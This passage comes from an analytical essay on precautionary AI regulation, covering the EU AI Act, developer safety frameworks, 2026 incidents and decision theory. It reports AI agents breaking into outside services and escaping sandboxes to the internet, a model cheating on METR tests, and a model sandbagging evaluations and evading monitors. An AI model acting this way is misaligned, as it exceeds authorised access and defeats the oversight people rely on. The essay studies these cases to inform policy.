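A company that signs this chapter agrees to a procedure for each systemic risk:

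1. It defines in advance how much risk it will accept, normally by levels of capability that it can measure.
2. It tests the model and analyses the risk.
3. It adds a safety margin for uncertainty.
4. It continues to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

The safety margin has to allow for several kinds of error. A model may improve after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, or users may get around the safeguards. Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous if it can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. The model completes 40%. If better tools raised the scores of earlier models by 15 percentage points after release, the company should plan for 55%, and the model fails. (These figures are invented.)

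If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary. It then adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The code also refers to the precautionary principle for systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available scientific data. Companies should therefore consider where current research is heading when they look for such risks.

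Under the fourth step, a company that cannot reach a conclusion about a risk may not proceed, because it has not found the risk acceptable. This is much closer to strong precaution than the rest of the Act. But the company chooses its own levels and safety margin, so it can often avoid having to stop by choosing less demanding ones. It also needs some basis for the margin, and a company whose model has a new kind of ability cannot learn from earlier models as the company in the example could.

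The code of practice is voluntary. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it noted that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a provider complies with the law. Providers that do not sign must show in another way that they meet their duties.

In a March 2026 *Science* article listed by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Mougan and colleagues stress that proportionality also binds the regulator, which has to match its demands for testing to their purpose. In their staged approach, an inconclusive test leads to further tests. Meanwhile, under the code, a signatory has to wait until it finds the risk acceptable.

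### Precaution or constitutional values

Scholars disagree about whether the Act is precautionary. Teichmann thinks the bans in Article 5 are precautionary because they prohibit practices such as social scoring before serious harm occurs. In *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, Vargas and De Gregorio (2026) also see elements of precaution in the bans and in the technical threshold for general-purpose models. But they argue that EU digital law as a whole has moved from scientific evidence towards constitutional values such as privacy and democracy.

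They give two reasons for the change. Scientists can test a food additive, but they find it much harder to measure how misinformation or a biased algorithm affects society. A few large companies also control most of the data and knowledge that regulators would need. The EU therefore makes these companies assess how their products affect people's rights and uses the law to limit their power.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, similarly says in *Prohibited practices* that the bans concern practices that "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values". On this view, an employer who reads workers' emotions from their faces does something wrong even if nobody can measure the damage. Such a ban does not depend on a forecast, so it avoids most of the problems that uncertainty causes in the weight formula.

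But legislators can only condemn a practice they can describe. They know what social scoring is and can decide that it has no place in Europe. With an agent that might do almost anything, there is no particular practice to condemn, so a law based on values still needs some rule about missing evidence.

Other critics think the Act is based too little on evidence. Carey agrees with Ebers and Kusche that its reliance on risk is partly arbitrary. When the Commission proposed the Act, it conceded that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Legislators then settled much of the list of banned and high-risk uses through political compromise. The Act also lacks a general comparison of risks and benefits, whereas under medical device law, a device that nobody can fully explain may be acceptable if it helps patients enough.

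More evidence would improve the categories for familiar uses, such as software that sorts job applications, but there may be no accident statistics yet for new agents. Teichmann's proposal is more useful for such agents because it would adjust the main duties to how uncertain a risk is as well as how severe the harm would be. An untested agent would then need closer oversight than a well-tested one doing the same job. Article 14 can be read this way, although it doesn't specify how much closer the oversight should be.

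### What is in force

The EU is introducing the Act in stages:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission's powers over those models, including recall | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
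| Duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 9 and 14, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and because it expected the original date to raise companies' costs too much. Companies can sell these systems before the duties apply, whereas a prior approval requirement would have kept them off the market until the standards were ready.

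A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. An agent's behaviour can drift without a design change, so an old agent could become less predictable and still be exempt.

Enforcement of the bans began slowly. Authorities have been able to penalise violations since August 2025, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that by early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. In some countries, different authorities enforce different prohibitions. The Commission's power to recall a general-purpose model was only a few months old by late 2026.

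## What AI developers do when they cannot rule out a danger

Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, have their own rules in addition to any commitments under the EU's code of practice. Each company names certain dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and promises stricter safeguards for any model that crosses one. These rules matter most when tests are inconclusive. Both companies have applied stricter safeguards because they could not show that a model was below a threshold. This approach comes close to proportional oversight, whereas waiting for proof of danger would let missing evidence count in the model's favour.

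### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established how much the model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its policy required stricter safeguards for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below one. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these safeguards, but Opus 4 did so much better on the main tests that Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for them, according to a longer report by the company.

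The standard had two parts. Programs checked questions and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of information about such weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft, including a limit on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Because the weights are a very large file, Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limit low enough to notice a theft before the copying was finished.

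This precaution had limited downsides. If Opus 4 was harmless, some users lost legitimate answers and the company used a moderate amount of extra computing power. Anthropic could still sell the model, and it could relax the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. It also had to rule out the need for even stricter protections, so the rule still relied on tests to exclude a higher level of danger.

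### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI had to apply a similar rule when doing so was much more burdensome. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards even while developing it.

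In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue under monitoring.

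The company also applies the rule on a much smaller scale. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), if the company's monitoring system reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The pause lasts only until someone resolves the doubt.

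OpenAI resolved the doubt about Astra with further tests. The model scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical. Two days later the company began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra, but initially reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers.

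### Why OpenAI limited access

OpenAI stopped some work when it was unsure whether Astra was Critical, then released the model once it was sure that it was. These decisions are less contradictory than they seem, because the framework restricts models according to their safeguards, and OpenAI concluded that the safeguards it had added in August reduced the danger enough for release. This amounts to prior approval in which the developer is also the approving authority.

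Limited access also kept benefits that a ban would have lost. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software helps the people who repair the software as much as it helps an attacker, and OpenAI wants defenders to find such flaws first. Most other users do not need this ability. A court applying the necessity test would therefore ask why a complete ban was necessary if the company could withhold only the dangerous function.

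The answer depends on whether OpenAI can in fact withhold the ability, because Astra still has it and the safeguards have to recognise and stop forbidden requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 59%. The real figure should be lower because other programs also check the requests, and OpenAI can act against suspicious accounts. Still, a high refusal rate alone does not put a limit on misuse, because attackers can try repeatedly.

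The safeguards may also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI identifies a second danger, that Astra might attack something without being asked. Restricting who may use its cyber functions does little about this, and the company relies on training and monitoring instead. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face intrusion, with the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. After 100 independent runs without an attempt, for example, the upper bound on the rate of attempts would still be about 3%.

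Monitoring has become harder. Monitors read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating thoughts. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from such tests, and that Astra breaks fewer rules overall.

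### Tests that no longer give an upper limit

The "cannot rule out" rule needs tests that can sometimes rule a danger out. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, produces the best-known measure of how long a task an AI model can complete on its own. A model's "50% time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In its January update, METR (2026) increased the number of test tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. If a model can do most of these, the tests provide little information about the limit of its ability. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

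GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. It exploited errors in the tests or used forbidden methods to get a better score. The estimate that METR (2026) published in June depends on how the testers count these attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
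| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. That makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest work, but it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. For someone worried about loss of control, success by breaking the rules is itself a sign of danger. Leaving out the cheating avoids having to count it as either failure or success, but removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval is then more than five years of full-time work, which is useless as a limit.

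METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not Critical in another category, the ability to improve AI itself, because the long-term trend and other scores suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This judgement was reasonable, but OpenAI had supplied the other scores, and a trend cannot rule out a sudden jump.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It warned that it might worry more about a later model with much less visible misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to hide it. Astra raises this concern because it breaks fewer rules in tests and is better at evading monitors when told to. Its low count of violations could mean either that its training worked or that it conceals more.

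### Incidents and pauses in 2026

Several incidents showed that developers had misjudged what their systems would do. OpenAI's agents broke into four services besides Hugging Face in July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* links to a report that Anthropic's Claude had breached three companies during testing. In September another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

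Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, mainly large training runs and its own staff's use of models. It did not monitor every evaluation in which a model could use tools, and the Hugging Face intrusion began in an evaluation. A developer that allocates oversight by expected danger will give too little to work whose danger it underestimates. OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

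OpenAI also stopped its staff from using a new model built for long tasks after the model caused incidents. The company concluded that safeguards should check what a sequence of actions is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed.

The companies held back other work too:

| What the company held back | For how long | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: one kind of training for its latest models | Two weeks after the July intrusion | Better isolation and monitoring |
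| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Agents had attacked the defences and staff had repaired the flaws they found |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | Nothing yet |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic has to be satisfied with its progress on safety |

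The training OpenAI paused in the summer was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a program rewards good results. Models often use tools during this training, so the training can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to the model.

The third pause came after the September incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of testing its repairs, in which its own agents escaped their closed environments and reached the live internet. Staff then fixed the weaknesses the agents had used. OpenAI says it found no easy way for the agents to escape while hiding their activity. The exercise made the system safer, but it could reveal only flaws that current agents can find.

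GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer withholding a finished product. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. This resembles the Kalkar rule on precautions that do not yet exist, except that no authority has refused permission and OpenAI can reverse its decision without an authority's approval.

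### Safety cases before training

On 28 September OpenAI called for developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run with their most advanced models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants. By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases internally, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release.

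OpenAI's September guidelines give several senior managers the power to veto a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The people in charge of the run are also held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responds to a serious alarm in time, the run should pause automatically. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set limits at which training has to stop. The guidelines do not cover how a model is used after training.

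A safety case is harder to make for training a model than for a finished car. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deployment. During training, however, the model changes every day and is meant to become more capable, so evidence gathered on Monday may not apply on Friday. The argument has to rest mainly on things that stay the same, such as a network with no internet connection, and on stopping points where staff test the model again. OpenAI says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, which limits the possible harm somewhat even if nobody knows what the model will learn.

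In an earlier sketch of such arguments, Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, but thought a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible. Without such a bound, reviewers have to judge whether several imperfect safeguards are enough together. If one weakness can defeat them all, adding more helps less than it seems to.

### Evaluators inside the companies

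Outsiders who test only a finished model cannot check most of these safeguards. METR said in June that it would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether its models were learning to evade monitoring. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working within a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI.

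Reviewers with more internal access have already found things that the companies had missed or not published. In October the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. METR also examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

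Evaluators can have access to a model without being independent of its developer. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions based on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A company can also stop inviting evaluators. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a law requiring all leading developers to admit evaluators, in a system similar to bank supervision.

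### Companies that judge themselves

Until such a law exists, each company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

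A pause is hard to check too. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next training run or will see the day it starts, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. The post still accepts that the delay is real, because Anthropic had mentioned it in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would be a legal risk. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier is even harder to check. During that period, the company will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, but safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

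A company can also choose which dangers have thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked only dangers that met five criteria, including being measurable. Long-range autonomy and self-replication did not yet meet all five, so OpenAI put them in a research category. It also removed the danger of AI persuading people from the framework. Requiring dangers to be measurable makes sense for a company that wants clear thresholds, but it can exclude the most uncertain dangers. For example, there could be no autonomy threshold for an agent that works for days in unpredictable ways.

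Developers can rewrite a threshold or a promise when it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Critics had complained about changed commitments before. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether Anthropic had technically not broken its original promise, because it treated Opus 4 only *as if* it had reached the threshold. A safeguard adopted "as a precaution" can protect people as well as a required one, but it leaves unclear which obligations apply.

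Rewriting a rule is sometimes justified. After the July intrusion, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework because the old one did not deal well enough with dangers during training. The judges in the Kalkar case preferred flexible safety standards for a similar reason. But in that case a parliament had set the standard and courts could review how officials applied it, whereas Anthropic needed no outside approval for its change in February.

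### The cost of holding back

The February change also shows how competition affects these rules. Whether Anthropic has a lead doesn't affect how dangerous its own model is, so under proportional oversight it shouldn't affect what the model may do. Companies reply that it does affect the total danger, because if a careful developer stops, a less careful one may get ahead. Steel's requirement that precautions be consistent gives this argument some support, since a pause that led to more dangerous systems elsewhere would defeat its own purpose. But almost every developer can claim to be more careful than the others. OpenAI admits it doesn't know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

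Delays do set the companies back. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though this is weak evidence because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day. The delay also affected a future model, while Anthropic continued to sell its existing ones.

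In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei's main reply to those who want development to stop is that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He considers a general halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He also thinks careful companies can start a "race to the top". Rival companies often become more interested in a safety practice when Anthropic's new employees tell them it was why they chose Anthropic.

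The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy also speeds up the race to build more powerful AI, which is a poor trade if even the best current practices are inadequate. The tests cannot settle whether they are adequate. Amodei may be right that good choices reduce the danger, but that does not show that they reduce it to a tolerable level.

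Both companies accept that voluntary rules are not enough. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls for mandatory national rules based on capability. Under such rules, a developer that held back would lose less ground to its competitors, because they would have to stop at the same point. Proposals for statutory bans go further, because the bans would stay in place whatever safeguards developers adopted.

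At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing a limit, and for the first limit they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI says Astra is already harder to monitor than its predecessor. To set the limits, OpenAI wants to combine perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. But its chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, so a regulator would again have to rely on the developer's account of how capable its model is.

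## When a ban is worth its cost

A developer that delays a model gives up income but may learn whether the model is dangerous. A government that bans a type of system makes a similar trade on behalf of everyone. Decision theory and economics can help show when that trade is worthwhile, even if nobody knows how likely the danger is.

### Deploy, wait or ban

Suppose a government has to decide about a new agent that manages hospitals' computers. (The figures are invented, in millions of euros.) Deploying the agent gains 100, but with probability p it is dangerous and also causes a loss of 5,000 that nobody can undo. The government has three options:

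- Deploy now: the expected value is 100 − 5,000p, which breaks even at p = 2%.
- Wait: a moratorium costs 10, and research during it reveals whether the agent is dangerous. If it is safe, the government allows it and gains 100. The expected value is 100(1 − p) − 10, or 90 − 100p.
- Ban the agent permanently: the value is 0.

| Probability of danger (p) | Deploy now | Wait | Permanent ban | Best option |
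|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 89.9 | 0 | Deploy now |
| 1% | 50 | 89 | 0 | Wait |
| 5% | −150 | 85 | 0 | Wait |
| 50% | −2,400 | 40 | 0 | Wait |
| 95% | −4,650 | −5 | 0 | Permanent ban |

Waiting is better than immediate deployment once p exceeds 10/4,900, or about 0.2%, and better than a permanent ban unless p exceeds 90%. The government therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of p. If some experts put the danger at 1% and others at 50%, they should all recommend waiting.

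Waiting has this advantage only if the government learns something from it. Otherwise, the government faces the same choice after the moratorium and has lost 10. It should instead deploy the agent at once if p is below 2% and ban it permanently if p is above 2%, a threshold far below 90%.

Most research falls between these extremes. Suppose it never rejects a safe agent but misses some dangerous ones, which the government then deploys. At p = 5%, research has to detect at least 65% of dangerous agents for waiting to be better than a ban. At 10% it has to detect about 84%, and at 50% more than 98%. These rates are hard to reach when agents recognise tests and behave well in them, which makes a ban more attractive.

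### The value of keeping options open

Economists call the advantage of waiting over the better immediate choice "quasi-option value". At p = 2%, deploying and banning are both worth 0 and waiting is worth 88, so the quasi-option value is 88. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the idea for wilderness that people might later value more but could not restore after building on it.

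Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make too many irreversible decisions, even if they don't particularly dislike risk. For the hospital agent at p = 1%, waiting is worth 89 and deployment is worth 50 on average, but a planner who considered only that positive average would deploy.

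The result depends on the harm being irreversible. If the hospitals could withdraw a dangerous agent in time to limit the loss to 200, waiting would be better than immediate deployment only if p were above 10%. The result also depends on being able to learn during the delay. According to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, delay gains nothing if the ignorance "cannot be resolved". The result holds most reliably for all-or-nothing choices, because a government that can deploy a technology on a small scale may learn more by doing so than by waiting.

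Delay can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where postponing controls avoids spending that might prove unnecessary but lets warming continue. If the hospital agent would have prevented deaths, lifting the moratorium later won't save those patients, and the loss from waiting may be much more than 10. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. A more useful question is how far each option limits later choices. A government can lift a moratorium next year, but it may be unable to remove an agent that has copied itself to other people's machines.

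Quasi-option value may also matter less than the basic figures. The OECD describes research on forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty justified more conservation but affected the result much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world. For the hospital agent, reducing the possible loss from 5,000 to 500 would raise the probability at which waiting is better than deployment from 0.2% to 2.5%.

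### Losses without a known limit

The calculation so far assumes that the agent cannot cause a loss greater than 5,000. Suppose the agent causes a loss of 5,000 with probability 1%, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes it only five times less likely. The loss of 5,000 adds 50 to the expected loss, a loss of 50,000 adds 100, and a loss of 500,000 adds 200. The sum grows without limit, so no finite gain can outweigh it. If each tenfold increase instead made the loss twenty times less likely, the amounts would be 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and the sum would never exceed 100.

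A distribution has a "fat tail" if extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get larger. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that fat tails arise when people know too little to bound the damage narrowly enough, and that learning from new evidence does not remove them. The possibility of extreme losses can then dominate a cost-benefit analysis, even one that gives much less weight to harm in the distant future.

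The economist Nordhaus points out that Weitzman's most drastic conclusion, that standard analysis breaks down, holds only if the tail is fat and people are strongly averse to risk, so that each further loss hurts much more when they have little left. Economists later tested the conclusion on cost estimates from three widely used climate models. The estimates from two models did not support it, and those from the third did so mainly when the distant future carried considerable weight.

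Nobody has comparable estimates for AI, so it is unclear whether the distribution of AI losses has a fat tail. Alexy's weight formula avoids the problem by assuming that even the gravest harm has a finite score, but this assumption does not limit the harm itself. Weitzman's argument gives a government good reason to distrust an average loss calculated from a few familiar accidents. It favours measures that cap the loss, such as backups the AI agent cannot reach, and supports a ban if no such cap is available. But a ban could also have a fat tail if it might prevent people from stopping another catastrophe.

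### When the loss is final

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) compares society to a gambler who loses everything and cannot return to the game. A risk of such ruin may seem reasonable to take once, but it is not reasonable to take repeatedly. If an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin each time, the total chance is 63% after 10,000 repetitions and 95% after 30,000.

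They also treat ruin as an infinite loss because it affects all future time. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, so they reject cost-benefit analysis for such cases. They limit this rule to harm that is both irreversible and able to spread through a whole system, such as human extinction. For other harm, precaution is one consideration among several. For example, they want severe limits on genetically modified organisms, but they see the possible harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited and better understood.

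The rule would not apply to the hospital agent, since a loss of 5,000 is large but finite. If the possible loss were human extinction, waiting would be acceptable only if research were certain to detect any dangerous agent, because even a tiny chance of missing one would make the expected loss infinite. Taleb and colleagues ask for "near-certainty" about safety, which is more practical, but by their own arithmetic only complete certainty would be enough.

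The comparison with the gambler assumes that the risk does not fall quickly with experience. If engineers halved the risk after each use, starting from 1 in 10,000, the total risk would never exceed 1 in 5,000, however often people used the system. Developers would need evidence that they were reducing the risk this fast. Taleb and colleagues rightly warn that survival so far is not such evidence, because nobody would survive ruin to report it.

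Taleb and colleagues also suggest a way to proceed without probabilities. It is often easier to establish whether harm can spread than how likely it is, because scientists can study the connections it would travel through. An agent on an isolated hospital network has far fewer ways to affect the rest of the world than one with open internet access. Taleb and colleagues accept changing an activity to make ruin impossible, so their argument requires a ban only if isolation and similar measures cannot do that.

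### Guarding against the worst case

A simpler way to avoid using probabilities is the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If research is perfect, the worst outcome is −4,900 for deploying the hospital agent, −10 for waiting and 0 for a permanent ban. Maximin therefore selects the ban, even if the chance of danger is one in a million.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner wants to use maximin only where this kind of caution is reasonable. His version, which he calls the "Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle" after the philosopher John Rawls, has become influential in the debate about possible catastrophes that Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, examine. Gardiner sets four conditions:

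1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about any gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they reject have outcomes they could hardly accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Under these conditions, maximin no longer justifies a permanent ban on the hospital agent. A gain of 100 matters to patients, so the second condition fails. The third condition gives no reason to reject waiting, because a loss of 10 is bearable. The case for a ban would be much stronger for an agent that made advertisements slightly cheaper but could shut down power stations. It would also be stronger if research might fail to reveal that an agent is dangerous, because deploying it after waiting could cause the same catastrophe as deploying it at once.

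The fourth condition excludes far-fetched disasters, much as the judges in Pfizer excluded conjecture. Philosophers broadly agree that precaution needs such a limit but have struggled to say where it lies. *There is no core to precaution* questions whether any single rule can capture precaution, and argues that several practices from navigation together match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle.

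How long a ban based on the worst case lasts may depend on its justification. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two. Some people focus on the worst case because they cannot assign precise probabilities and prefer to assume unfavourable ones. They should reconsider a ban once testing provides reliable probabilities. Others give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities, so they may still support the ban after the uncertainty is gone.

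### Bans can have victims too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precaution forbids every course of action, including the precaution itself. Deploying the hospital agent might cause a disaster, but banning it might lead to the deaths of patients it would have saved. If any possible serious harm rules out an option, the government may neither allow the agent nor ban it.

Infinite losses make this problem worse. Someone could claim that a forbidden AI system would have stopped a pandemic that ends humanity. If any chance of extinction counts as an infinite loss, banning the system and allowing it both have infinite expected losses, and comparing them is meaningless.

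Steel answers Sunstein by requiring consistency, meaning that a precautionary rule must not count against the precaution it recommends. Such a rule specifies how serious the harm must be, how much evidence is needed, and what to do in response, and Steel would adjust these until the rule is consistent. For example, the government could require a plausible mechanism backed by experiments. Tests in which agents break into hospital networks might meet that standard, while a story about an undiscovered cure that a ban might prevent would not. The rule could then support a ban without also counting against it.

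Requiring more evidence does not help if there is equally strong evidence that the ban would cause harm. Suppose trials show that the agent detects infections early, and that without it there is a probability q of an epidemic with the same loss of 5,000. The ban has an expected value of −5,000q. If deployment would prevent the epidemic, the ban is better than immediate deployment only if p exceeds q by more than two percentage points. At p = 6% and q = 5%, deployment is better, but a government that considered only the danger from the agent would ban it.

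Sunstein's objection therefore defeats a rule that considers only the risks of new technology, but not precaution in general, because the harm on one side may be more severe, better supported by evidence or harder to reverse. A government can also reduce the harm from a ban, for example by paying for more infection tests while the agent is off the market.

### Slower adoption while society learns

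Unlike the hospital example, economic models of AI regulation take into account that companies decide whether to use the technology and do not bear all the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

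In their model, society becomes more optimistic with each year that passes without a disaster. It should therefore start with the least harmful sectors and add the others as the danger comes to seem less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with the following assumptions:

- The initial probability that a disaster will ever happen is 20%.
- If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive.
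- Half of the sectors using the technology when it arrives cannot switch back.
- The damage in each sector is one to five times its output.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because a short delay matters less when future gains are so large. If the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster progress calls for faster adoption.

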